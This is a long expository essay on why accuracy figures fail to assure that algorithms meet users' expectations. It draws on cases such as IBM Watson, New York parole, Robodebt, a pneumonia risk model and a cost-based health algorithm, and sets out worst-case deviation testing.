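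The concordance rates also don't measure how harmful the mismatches would have been. Unsafe advice for one patient in a hundred would hardly change a concordance of 93 per cent. STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) described company slides that listed "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". IBM called the report neither accurate nor timely, and Fortune (2018) noted that no patients had come to harm.

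The slides largely blamed Watson's training. IBM and the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York had used a small number of invented cases, and the recommendations reflected the expertise of a few specialists for each type of cancer. The hospital, quoted in Advisory Board (2018), responded that old patient records do not necessarily reflect the newest standards of care, and that invented cases allow for more varied treatments. This is a reasonable argument against copying past decisions, but the approach also meant that Watson learned from one group of experts while researchers elsewhere compared it with others. The Deakin Applied Artificial Intelligence Initiative instead says that Watson could not handle the messy data and complicated workflows of real hospitals. A concordance study would miss that problem if the researchers tidied the records before entering them.

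### Parole in New York

Matching the expert is a poor goal if the expert decides badly. In *An algorithmic assessment of parole decisions*, Hannah Laqueur and Ryan Copus trained a risk model on 4,168 people whom the New York State Parole Board had paroled between 2012 and 2015, using 91 variables such as age, sentence and previous arrests. The model predicted whether each person would face any arrest, or an arrest for a violent felony, within three years. They then ranked prisoners by predicted risk and worked out what would have happened if the board had released those with the lowest risk first.

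The researchers estimate that the parole board could have more than doubled its release rate and eliminated racial disparities in release without raising either arrest rate. UC Davis Health's *Artificial intelligence could aid in evaluating parole decisions* reports that the people the board refused had very similar predicted risks to those it released. To check that the model also worked for people unlike those it was trained on, the researchers tested it on 6,784 prisoners whom the board had refused and who left at the end of their maximum sentences.

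An algorithm that copied this board perfectly would have zero deviation in every scenario, and it would keep the same low-risk prisoners in prison. The risk model would fail the expert-match test by a wide margin, even though it may well be better at identifying who is safe to release.

But the study does not quite prove that the board was wrong. Doubling the number of parolees at the same arrest rate would double the number of parolees arrested, for example from 300 of 1,000 to 600 of 2,000. Some of the extra arrests would have happened anyway, after the prisoners had finished their sentences. A board may also refuse parole because a crime was especially grave, even if it thinks the prisoner is safe. Laqueur and Copus treat such refusals as costly "non-risk-based" decisions, which is fair if the board's purpose is public safety but not if its purpose includes punishment. They see a use for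 an algorithm in diagnosing problems with the board's decisions, but do not want it to replace the board.

### When experts disagree

An expert-match test also needs the experts to agree with one another, which they often do not. Suppose two recruiters each read the same 1,000 applications and disagree about whether to shortlist 150 of them. In each of those 150 cases, a program has to side with one recruiter against the other. Its disagreements with the two recruiters therefore add up to at least 150, an average of 75 each, or 7.5 per cent. If d(1, 2) is the share of cases on which the experts differ, and d(A, 1) and d(A, 2) are the algorithm's rates of disagreement with each of them, then

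d(A, 1) + d(A, 2) ≥ d(1, 2)

The program reaches the minimum average deviation of 7.5 per cent only if it agrees with both recruiters on all 850 applications where they agree with each other. Better training cannot reduce the average further, so no program can have zero deviation from both recruiters.

Scores have a similar limit. If one recruiter gives an applicant 8 out of 10 and another gives 4, a program that gives 6 has a squared deviation of 4 from each. Any other score would be further from one of them. In general, if two experts' scores for a case differ by D, the program's squared deviation from at least one of them is (D/2)² or more. So if two recruiters are six points apart on an applicant, no program can meet a tolerance below 9 for both.

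It would be too lenient to treat the program as a third recruiter and accept it if it disagrees with each of the others no more often than they disagree with each other. The program could side with each recruiter on 75 of the 150 applications they dispute, then contradict both on another 75 where they agree, making decisions that neither would make. It would still pass, because it would disagree with each recruiter on 150 applications, the same number on which they disagree with each other.

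It would be better to test the cases where experts agree separately from those where they disagree. The program has to match the experts in the first group. In the second, the tester can accept either answer or require the program to refer the case to a person. This takes at least two expert readings of every test case, which doubles the most expensive part of the work. The Watson studies would have benefited from something like this, because a concordance of 80 per cent would be impressive if two good tumour boards agreed on 82 per cent of patients, but worrying if they agreed on 98 per cent.

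### Specification and Robodebt

To test an algorithm against a written specification, the tester works out which decisions the rule allows in scenario x. The tester then sets f(x) to the distance between the algorithm's decision and the nearest allowed one, which is zero if the algorithm's decision is itself allowed. The test therefore relies on the rule being correct.

Australia's Robodebt scheme followed its rule but was still unlawful. Murray, Cheong and Paterson (2023), in *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt*, explain how it worked. The welfare agency, Centrelink, paid benefits fortnightly, while the tax office held annual income figures. The algorithm spread each person's annual income evenly over the year and compared the result with their fortnightly benefits. If someone seemed to have been overpaid, it sent them a debt notice.

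Suppose a casual worker earns A$2,000 in each of thirteen fortnights and claims benefits in the other thirteen, when she earns nothing. Her annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the algorithm would treat her as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight she had no work, and would conclude that Centrelink had overpaid her. In 2019 the Federal Court declared that debt notices issued under the scheme were invalid. The failings cost the government about A$565 million.

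The algorithm had zero deviation from its designers' rule for this worker and everyone else, but comparing its output with what she had actually earned each fortnight made its error obvious. Murray and colleagues point out that the algorithm was simple enough for the harm to be predictable from the outset. Anyone with a casual worker's payslips could have found a failure without a clever search for rare ones.

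The Deakin group's Research Council project accepts specifications from designers "and/or" regulators. The choice between "and" and "or" determines whether Robodebt passes, because the scheme's decisions met its designer's specification but did not satisfy the law.

### Predictability

A user can work safely with an imperfect algorithm if she knows where it fails. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people form such beliefs about language models. Let M be a model, let t(x, M) be 1 if it answers question x correctly and 0 if it does not, and let h(x | M) be the share of users' questions to it that are x. Its performance in use is

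Σ h(x | M) × t(x, M)

An ordinary benchmark tests every model on the same fixed set of questions. In practice, people choose what to ask based on what they think the model can do.

A more capable model can therefore do worse. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can answer every arithmetic question and nothing else, and a broader model that can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. Users of the arithmetic model soon discover its limits and ask it only arithmetic, so if they ask 100 questions, it gets all 100 right. Users of the broader model see it solve hard calculus problems and trust it with all their mathematics. If they ask 100 questions of each of the three kinds, it gets 200 out of 300 right. The broader model still gives 100 more correct answers, so its users are worse off only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good. That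 is likely in medicine and less likely in brainstorming.

To measure how people generalise, the researchers collected 18,972 examples covering 79 kinds of task. A participant estimated the chance that a language model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered another question, and then revised the estimate. Most random pairs of questions did not change the estimate, because people saw no connection between the two questions. But the changes followed a pattern, and BERT, a small language model from 2018, learned to predict which pairs would cause them. Given one pair that changed an estimate and one that did not, BERT ranked them correctly about 81 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for a baseline that used only whether the earlier answer was right.

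Vafa and colleagues then scored eight language models on how well people's beliefs fitted their real abilities. For each question the score is

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if not, b is the user's belief that it will, and α is the weight on wrong answers. The score rises when users are confident about right answers or doubtful about wrong ones. A user with weight α should rely on the model only if she thinks its chance of being right is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50 per cent when α is 1 and 99 per cent when α is 99. At the 50 per cent threshold GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569. At the 99 per cent threshold it had the worst, 0.379, while the much smaller Alpaca had the best, 0.392. The researchers conclude that larger models can make people overconfident.

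The evidence for that reversal is fairly weak. The gap between the best and worst models at the highest threshold is only 0.013, and it comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions, with BERT's predictions used in place of human beliefs. All eight models date from 2023 or earlier, so their ranking is out of date.

People's tendency to misjudge AI systems seems to persist. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing contrary evidence. This assumption works well enough for judging other people, since someone who can do multivariable calculus can nearly always do single-variable calculus. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) applies similar reasoning to exams. An exam written for humans is a valid test of a language model only if the model misunderstands concepts in the ways humans do, but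 the study found high rates of misunderstandings unlike those of humans.

Users also misjudge what an AI would choose for them. He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, asked people to make economic choices, such as how much risk to take, and then to predict what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf. Accurate predictions earned a bonus. In every problem the average prediction was much closer to the average human choice than to the AI's choice. Individual predictions also leaned towards the person's own choice, and experience with AI did not make people more accurate. He and colleagues describe the predicted choice as

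ρ × own choice + (1 − ρ) × average human choice + r × AI's bias

where the bias is how far the AI's choice lies from the human average, and ρ and r are between 0 and 1. A user with accurate beliefs has ρ = 0 and r = 1. Suppose that people on average would put $50 into a risky investment, a particular user would put in $70, and the AI puts in $20, a bias of −$30. If ρ and r are both a half, the user expects the AI to invest 35 + 25 − 15 = $45, more than twice the real amount. In the researchers' model, improving an AI's alignment can even harm users, because they hand over decisions that they should have kept.

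GPT-4o is now an older model, and He and colleagues accept that newer ones may be closer to what people expect. They think people's tendency to project their own preferences onto AI will last longer. It does not depend on what the AI chooses, and people project onto other humans to a similar extent.

Predictable mistakes need not resemble human ones. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people an AI tool that drew diagrams and made one, three or five errors in ten attempts. For some participants the errors fell on the simplest diagrams, and for others on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 21 cents after five. Bids averaged 23 cents when the errors fell on easy diagrams and 25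 cents when they fell on hard ones, a difference that was smaller than the researchers had expected and not statistically significant. They suggest that reliance depends partly on how clearly users can see the tool's limits. People rely on a calculator without hesitation, though it is nothing like a person, because they know what it can do. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) likewise treats a tool's usefulness as depending on both its average quality and whether users can find the areas where it is reliable.

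A developer can sometimes make an algorithm more predictable without changing it, by telling users where it fails. But predictability is a weak standard on its own, because a program that rejects every woman is perfectly predictable.

### Updates that break users' expectations

An update can change an algorithm's weaknesses after users have learned them. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor whose software predicts with 95 per cent accuracy which patients will return to hospital. After a year she has learned that she can trust it for elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98 per cent accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients.

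Suppose a clinician uses prediction software for 1,000 patients. The old version is wrong about 50 of them, all younger people whose predictions she checks, so she catches every mistake. The new version is wrong about 20, all elderly people whose predictions she accepts without checking. The software makes fewer mistakes, but the number she misses rises from zero to 20.

Bansal and colleagues tested this effect with a game in which online workers judged whether objects were defective, with help from an AI called Marvin. Accepting Marvin's advice earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong. Workers could instead pay for a perfect answer, for a net gain of zero. Marvin was right 80 per cent of the time, so accepting all its advice also earned nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0). To make money, workers had to learn where it failed, for example on blue squares. Halfway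 through the 150 rounds, some workers received a version of Marvin that was 85 per cent accurate. They earned more than they would have without the update if the new version made no new kinds of error, but less if it did, because they had to learn its weaknesses again.

The researchers' compatibility score is the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right. They trained programs on 200 examples, retrained them on 5,000, and found scores between 0.40 and 0.76 for predicting reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital, even though overall performance improved. Developers can raise the score by penalizing mistakes more heavily during training on cases that the old version got right. Up to a point, this lowers accuracy only slightly.

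A high score does not guarantee that users are safe. In the doctor's case, the old version was right about 950 patients and the new one is right about 930 of those, which gives a score of 0.98. All 20 new mistakes are in cases she no longer checks. Bansal and colleagues therefore define a stricter, "local" compatibility, which requires an update to preserve every correct recommendation the user would have trusted. To measure it, a developer has to find out what each user trusts.

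Researchers have since found the same problem in language models. *MUSCLE* (2024) reports significant regressions on various tasks after updates to open models, and proposes adding a component to make a new version behave more like the old one. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) studies "negative flips", answers that change from right to wrong. The share of previously correct answers that flip is one minus Bansal and colleagues' compatibility score. As the title indicates, no single signal reliably shows which answers will flip, so a user cannot easily tell which of her habits an update has made unsafe.

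### Values

An algorithm can decide differently from an expert and still serve the expert's purposes. If two applicants are equally good and the interview list has one place left, the recruiter loses nothing when the program picks the one she would have left out. A test based on values therefore measures how much the user loses by a decision, rather than how far the decision differs from her own.

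Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, set out to design such a test for robots and other agents. They compare it to a driving test, a short set of questions that a person could put to any agent. They represent the human's values by a reward function, which gives points to each situation. V*(s) is the total reward, by the human's scoring, that the best possible behaviour would earn from situation s, and V(s) is what the agent's behaviour would earn. The agent is aligned to within ε if

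V*(s) − V(s) ≤ ε for every situation s

This has the same form as the Deakin condition f(x) ≤ τ, with lost value in place of distance from the gold standard.

A short test can be enough because each answer covers many situations. Brown and colleagues assume that rewards are weighted sums of known features. In one example, an agent crosses a grid on which the human gives 50 points for reaching the goal, −1 for each white square and −50 for each square of water. An agent's preference for one route over another rules out every set of weights that would favour the other. The tester works out which comparisons would exclude all the unacceptable weights and drops any that are redundant. Two comparisons remain on this grid. The agent must prefer going to the goal over crossing more white squares, and white squares over water. Any agent that meets the method's assumptions and answers both correctly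 will take a best route from every square, even if its weights differ from the human's.

The assumptions are strong. The agent must be rational, meaning it always does what is best by its own reward function, and it must share the human's features and answer honestly. A tester who can only watch what the agent does cannot verify exact alignment, because the agent might act differently the next time it is in the same situation. In a driving simulation with an artificial "human" whose values the researchers knew, the best tests were 100 per cent accurate, and one had only six questions. In a small pilot with real people's preferences, accuracy was 72 per cent.

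The approach could still help with the New York case. A tester could ask parole board members whether they would accept two more arrests for ten more releases, and whether their answer would change if the crimes were serious. Consistent answers would show whether the board refused low-risk prisoners because it misjudged their risk or because it wanted to punish them further. Comparing its decisions with later arrests cannot distinguish between these reasons.

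The answers might not be consistent, though. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) describes human values as multiple, competing, changeable and highly sensitive to context, so a single set of weights may not exist. Having a language model guess what users want is a poor substitute for asking them. In *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations* (2026), users expressed about three expectations each on average, and the strongest model anticipated only around 40 per cent of them. Models were better at anticipating expectations about presentation than about matters such as compliance. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a behavioural test provides no information about behaviour outside the situations it covers. Brown and colleagues avoid this limit only by assuming that the agent is rational.

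### Whose expectations count

"The user" may be several people who want different things. Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, consider an employment service where an algorithm recommends which jobseekers should receive training. Politicians or senior managers choose the algorithm to serve a social goal, such as lowering unemployment, while case officers review each recommendation and make the final decision. If the officers may overrule the algorithm freely, the people who chose it have no control over the results. Even if officers may change only a small share of decisions, managers who ignore what the officers will do can choose the wrong algorithm. An algorithm that matches the managers' intentions may therefore look wrong to the officers, and both groups could claim to be its users.

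Other people also have expectations of a shortlisting program. The company that sells it expects it to work as documented, a regulator expects it to obey employment law, and an applicant expects a fair reading. The Deakin group mostly starts from the recruiter's expectations, for good reasons. She is answerable for the shortlist and will struggle to defend choices she would never have made. She may know things about the job that aren't in the data. A tester can also ask her about any application, including the rejected ones.

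The main objection to this test is that the user's judgement may be bad, as it was in Amazon's hiring record and may have been in New York's parole decisions. The people harmed by that judgement have no say in the test, and an algorithm that copies it can spread it to far more cases.

Defenders of the user's standard can reply that a disagreement need not count against the program. When the recruiter reads an application that the program ranked very differently, she may realise that the program was right. This is a good reason to search for disagreements, but not to pass or fail a program on deviation alone, because a program that shared all her prejudices would give her no disagreements to reconsider.

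The gold standard could also be the recruiter's considered judgement rather than her everyday decisions. She could read test applications without names, with plenty of time and a colleague to challenge her. New York's parole board might likewise have released more people if it had seen Laqueur and Copus's risk estimates. Careful judgement is probably a better standard, but it is slower and more expensive to obtain. The program's decisions would also differ from the recruiter's usual ones, which she may see as a fault.

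The most convincing reply is that the user's preferences should count only within limits set by law. The tester would first check that the program's decisions are lawful, then how closely they match what the recruiter wants. Robodebt fails the first check, and so does a program that copies a recruiter who favours men. The parole board's problem remains, since the study gives no evidence that its refusals were illegal. Judging whether they were mistakes would require evidence about outcomes and a decision about what parole is for.

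A test that looks only at decisions also cannot check some of what decision subjects expect. People who wanted to challenge a Robodebt notice had to produce payslips for the period in question, and many could not. Murray and colleagues count this reversal of the burden of proof among the scheme's basic faults, along with its disregard for fair procedure. A tester who compared each debt with the correct amount would have passed a notice for the right sum even if the person had no practical way to dispute it.

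## Why accuracy does not give assurance

Suppliers usually describe a program by its accuracy, and a buyer may take a high figure as a reason to trust the program with every case. The Deakin group's reason for testing differently comes down to a short argument:

1. Held-out accuracy is an average over a sample of cases.
2. Users need to know how the program decides in particular cases, including those where it goes most wrong.
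3. A program can have a good average and still deviate badly somewhere.
4. Accuracy alone therefore cannot show that a program stays within tolerance.

Accuracy is an average, so a system can have high accuracy and still deviate badly in some cases. Whether users need more than a good average is more open to dispute, because it depends on the consequences of a mistake. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) gives the example of a smart camera that occasionally takes an out-of-focus photo, which its owner can delete. It contrasts this with medical diagnosis and self-driving cars, where an error may be irreversible. A good average is therefore enough for the camera's owner but not for a patient's doctor.

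### Average and maximum deviation

Let p(x) be the share of cases in which scenario x occurs. As before, f(x) is the deviation in that scenario and X is the set of all scenarios that matter.

| | Expected deviation | Maximum deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | E[f(x)] = Σ p(x) × f(x), over all x in X | f(x*) = max f(x), over all x in X |
| Effect of how often a scenario occurs | Rare scenarios count for little | Every scenario counts equally |
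| What a random sample provides | An estimate that improves as the sample grows | Only a lower limit, because the sample may not include the worst scenario |

If f(x) is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, the expected deviation is the error rate, and accuracy is one minus that rate.

A limit on the maximum is also a limit on the average, since no average exceeds its largest value. The reverse is not true. No deviation is negative, so a single scenario cannot contribute more than the whole average, which means that

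f(x) ≤ E[f(x)] / p(x)

Suppose the program and the recruiter both score applications from 0 to 10, and the average squared deviation between their scores is 0.5. If one kind of application makes up half of the total, its average squared deviation can be at most 1. For a kind that makes up one in a thousand, the formula gives a limit of 500, which rules nothing out because the largest possible squared deviation on this scale is 100.

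The average deviation still limits how many cases can be outside tolerance. By Markov's inequality, the share of cases with a deviation above τ is at most E[f(x)]/τ. With an average of 0.5 and a tolerance of 4, at most 125 of every 1,000 applications are outside tolerance. The recruiter therefore knows that the program is acceptable for most applications, but does not know which ones.

The maximum, unlike the average, ignores how often large deviations occur. A program that is nine points out on one application and perfect on the rest has a maximum squared deviation of 81. A program that is eight points out on every application has a maximum of 64, so it scores better on this measure even though users would prefer the first program. A sensible user would want both the average and the maximum.

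### An invented example

A screener could decide 97 per cent of 10,000 applications correctly, by the recruiter's own judgement, and still wrongly reject 120 of the 150 applicants who have had a career break.

| Applicants | Number | Errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a career break | 150 | 120 | 20% |
| Without one | 9,850 | 180 | 98.2% |
| All | 10,000 | 300 | 97% |

People with career breaks are 1.5 per cent of the applicants but account for 40 per cent of the errors. Reducing their error rate to everyone else's would raise overall accuracy only from 97 to about 98.2 per cent, so a developer who cared only about overall accuracy would have little reason to make this change.

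Suppose a tester compares the screener with the recruiter on 500 randomly chosen applications. About 7 or 8 will come from people with a career break, and the screener will have wrongly rejected about 6 of them. The sample will contain about 15 errors, compared with about 9 without this flaw. But the count could easily be 11 or 19 by chance, so it is a poor way to tell the flawed screener from a sound one.

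The tester has a better chance if she reads the errors one by one, since six out of fifteen is a noticeable pattern. She could also look separately at applications with career breaks. To find 60 of them by random sampling, she would have to go through about 4,000 applications, but if she selects them deliberately, she only has to read the 60. To do that, she must first suspect that career breaks matter.

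### What random testing can show

Suppose a program makes no mistakes in 300 random tests. If its true failure rate were 1 per cent, the chance of that result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 per cent. The tester can therefore put an upper limit of about 1 per cent on the failure rate, with 95 per cent confidence. As a rule of thumb, n tests without a failure give a limit of about 3/n, so a limit of 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 tests.

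A failure rate of 1 per cent would still mean a hundred mistakes in 10,000 applications. The test doesn't show which applications they affect or how large they are. They might be scattered at random or all concern nurses who trained abroad, and each could be a near miss or a complete reversal of the recruiter's judgement. The limit on the failure rate also holds only while new applications resemble those the tester sampled.

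An accuracy test can miss a small group entirely. If a program wrongly rejects 30 of 10,000 applicants and is right about the rest, a random test of 300 applications will include none of those 30 about 40 per cent of the time.

Gopakumar and colleagues estimate how many random tests it would take to find the largest deviation. Suppose the deviation is close to its maximum only within a small region of width r, and the space of scenarios has width R in each of d dimensions. A random scenario falls in that region with probability of about (r/R)^d, so the tester needs about (R/r)^d tests on average to reach it once. If r/R is 0.01 and there are three dimensions, that is 100³, or a million tests. The group's alloy experiment varied the amounts of seven elements, which at the same ratio would require 100 trillion tests.

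These figures apply only if the failure depends on a narrow range in every dimension at once. If it depends on one feature alone, about a hundred tests are enough. If the region is a tenth as wide as the space in each dimension, three dimensions require only a thousand tests. A failure that needs an unusual combination, such as a career break, a rare qualification and a foreign employer, may therefore take a million tests to find, but a program that rejects everyone with a career break can be found with far fewer.

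The group expects its search method, Bayesian optimisation, to need far fewer tests. In the alloy experiment, the largest error on the training compositions was 0.27, but the search found a composition with an error of 0.59.

### The pneumonia model that learned from good care

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a case in which the most accurate program available might have been dangerous. In the mid-1990s, a research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home.

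Neural networks made the best predictions, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. But another method in the study, which produced readable rules, produced one saying that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia.

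Asthmatic patients with pneumonia died at a lower rate than the general population because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A model that learned this pattern would class asthmatics as low-risk, and a hospital that followed it might send them home without the intensive care that had lowered the death rate.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned that asthma lowers the risk. They knew several ways to correct this, such as removing asthma from the data, but they couldn't inspect the networks for similar problems. The networks might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk, if pregnant women also received intensive treatment. They chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could see and change the number attached to asthma.

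This case is strong evidence that a model can be accurate on average and still deviate dangerously from what its users expect. More testing of the same kind would not have helped, because the held-out patients had received the same care as the patients in the training data. If 5 per cent of asthmatics died after intensive care, a model that predicted 5 per cent was right, even if 20 per cent would have died at home. Checking accuracy on asthmatics alone would therefore have made the mistake look correct. Comparing the model's advice with a doctor's decision would probably have exposed it quickly, since the doctor would have admitted the asthmatic patients.

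Still, the danger was only a prediction, because the project never used the neural networks on patients. Nobody knows how many asthmatics the networks would have sent home. The researchers also used the rules to infer what the networks had learned.

Later work made that inference more plausible. Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the old datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, about 11 per cent of whom had died. They trained a newer kind of model on 9,847 of the patients and tested it on the other 4,352. This model adds up separate risk scores for each feature and for a few pairs of features, and a doctor can view each score as a graph. The model found the asthma pattern again. It also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps because they too had received earlier or more intensive care. In the abstract of a later talk, AAAS's *Intelligible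 Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the researchers say they believe the 1990s network had also learned the patterns for chest pain and heart disease. Nobody noticed at the time because the readable rules did not include those patterns. Correcting the network for asthma alone would therefore have left other patients at risk.

The newer model's AUC was 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression's 0.843, so using a readable model did not reduce accuracy on these data. But readability only helps if someone knows enough medicine to see that a graph looks wrong.

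### The health algorithm that predicted cost

A US health system used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for extra care, such as more appointments and help from dedicated nurses. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, 2019) obtained its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme. For other patients above the 55th, a doctor received the score and decided whether they would benefit.

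The researchers compared the scores with the patients' medical records. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients were therefore considerably sicker, on average, than white patients with the same score.

The difference arose because the algorithm predicted what a patient's care would cost, and its users treated cost as a measure of need. Black patients in the sample had more illnesses, so their care cost more on average, $8,442 a year compared with $7,540 for white patients. But the health system spent less on them than on white patients with the same needs, by $1,801 a year according to Healthcare Dive. An algorithm that predicted these costs perfectly would still underestimate how ill Black patients were.

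Obermeyer and colleagues estimate that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. Becker's Hospital Review reported that the algorithm's maker repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million insured patients and found 48,772 more chronic conditions among the Black patients.

This case supports the point that accuracy can only average what the developers chose to measure. It is weaker evidence about rare extremes, because the algorithm underestimated the needs of a large group rather than failing on a few odd cases. Searching for the largest deviation from actual cost would not have revealed the bias either, because the tester would have needed a gold standard that measured health.

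Label bias is a systematic difference between the recorded outcome and the one that matters. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that making a model better at predicting the recorded outcome can make it worse at predicting the one that matters. Its main example is a model that predicts arrests as a stand-in for crime. If two people have the same number of past arrests but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood, that person has probably committed fewer offences, because police there catch a larger share of them. A model that takes the neighbourhood into account correctly predicts more future arrests for that person, but wrongly implies more future crime.

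They also prove a general condition under which adding an input increases a model's expected squared error on the true outcome. The error increases if the model's prediction depends linearly on the new input and, among people who are alike in the other inputs, the new input is positively correlated with the recorded outcome and negatively correlated with the true one, or the reverse. A held-out test would show an improvement because it uses the recorded outcome. Developers often can't check whether the condition holds. In a study of 25,918 felony cases, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had to simulate the true offending because no record of it exists.

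### Models with equal scores that behave differently

Two programs trained on the same data can have the same accuracy and still behave differently in use. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it could produce many different programs with equally good held-out results. Since those results do not distinguish the programs, arbitrary details of the training determine which one is produced.

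One of their simplest examples is a model of an epidemic. Let β be the rate at which an infected person infects others per day, and D the average number of days for which people stay infectious. Early in an epidemic, when almost everyone can still catch the disease, infections grow at a rate of about

β − 1/D

Suppose infections are growing at 0.1 a day. This fits β = 0.2 with D = 10 and β = 0.6 with D = 2 equally well. In a city of a million people, the first pair implies a peak of about 153,000 people infected at once, and the second about 15,000. Both forecasts can match the early data closely, but those data cannot show which is right.

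The same thing happens in large neural networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained a standard image classifier 50 times with the same data and settings, changing only the random seed, a number that fixes arbitrary details such as the network's starting values. All 50 versions were about 75.9 per cent accurate on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A version's accuracy on ordinary photographs barely predicted how it would compare with the others on distorted ones. Even on the ordinary photographs, two versions with nearly the same accuracy gave different answers for 16 per cent of the images on average, so they were making different mistakes.

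A larger and more accurate classifier varied in a similar way. It classified 86.2 per cent of ordinary photographs correctly, again with a standard deviation of only 0.1 points, but the standard deviation on low-contrast images was 1.9 points.

Another of their experiments is closer to recruitment. They made 100 versions of a program that works out whom a pronoun refers to, all with accuracies between 96.0 and 96.5 per cent. They measured how strongly each version's links between jobs and gender followed the actual share of women in those jobs. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 and was only weakly related to accuracy. An employer who chose the most accurate version would in effect be choosing at random how much it relied on stereotypes.

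The medical results are more tentative. Ten versions of a program for detecting eye disease varied more in performance on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test. Ten versions of a program for skin conditions varied more within some skin types than overall, but sampling noise could explain the difference for all but one type.

These experiments are good evidence that programs with the same average accuracy can behave differently, and so that accuracy is a poor way to choose between them. They are less direct evidence about maximum deviation, because most of them measure another average, over an unusual set of cases, and none of the figures above is the worst error on a single case.

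A special test shows how one trained version behaves, and D'Amour and colleagues warn against applying its result to the whole method. So a supplier who retrains a program has to repeat the test, even if the data and the accuracy stay the same.

### Objections to a worst-case standard

The worst case may never occur. A search might find that a screener fails badly on a 25-year-old applicant with forty years of experience, a failure the recruiter could reasonably ignore. Leaving impossible scenarios out of X avoids this problem.

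Scenarios that are possible but very rare are harder to dismiss. A failure that affects one application in a million would occur about once a century for an employer that receives 10,000 applications a year, but would affect about fifty people a year in a service that handles 50 million. Dismissing such a scenario is reasonable if it is rare, the harm is modest and the mix of cases is stable. It is not reasonable if rare cases may become common, as career breaks might after a wave of redundancies, or if people can create the scenario on purpose.

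A large deviation may also come from a mistake in the gold standard. Suppose the recruiter means to give an applicant 10 but types 1 by accident, and the program gives 9. The squared deviation is 64 instead of 1. In a test of 500 applications, this slip adds only about 0.13 to the average squared deviation, but it could easily be the maximum. If the recruiter makes such slips in 1 per cent of cases, a test of 300 applications has about a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one.

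If the Deakin search favours broad regions of high deviation, as Gopakumar and colleagues hope, it offers some protection against stray errors, but it could also miss a real failure that is narrow. It is safer to ask the recruiter, or preferably a second one, to recheck the few largest deviations. The objection that the maximum may be a stray error is right when nobody has rechecked it, but much weaker once a second reading confirms the deviation.

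Some people would be satisfied with accuracy figures for separate groups. These would work well in the invented example, because a table with a row for career breaks would show an accuracy of 20 per cent. D'Amour and colleagues include this kind of comparison among their recommended tests. The comparison is enough when the tester knows which groups matter, the data identify them, each group is large enough to measure and the recorded outcome is the right one.

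Those conditions often fail. Twenty yes-or-no facts about an applicant can combine in more than a million ways, so 10,000 applications cover less than one per cent of the combinations. If the label is wrong, checking accuracy separately for each group still relies on the wrong label. The health algorithm predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients, according to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, so comparing its accuracy by race would not have revealed the problem. For the same reason, testing accuracy on asthmatics would not have revealed the asthma pattern.

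The most serious objection is that a program with a better average may save more people. Suppose doctors wrongly send home 40 of every 10,000 pneumonia patients, who then die, while a program would do this to only 25, including 20 asthmatics. A hospital that rejected the program because of its worst cases would lose 15 more patients in every 10,000. Doctors have bad worst cases too, so it would be unfair to judge only the program by them. The 1990s pneumonia project may have made a similar sacrifice when it chose a model with an AUC of 0.77 over one with 0.86, though nobody has worked out how many patients this affected.

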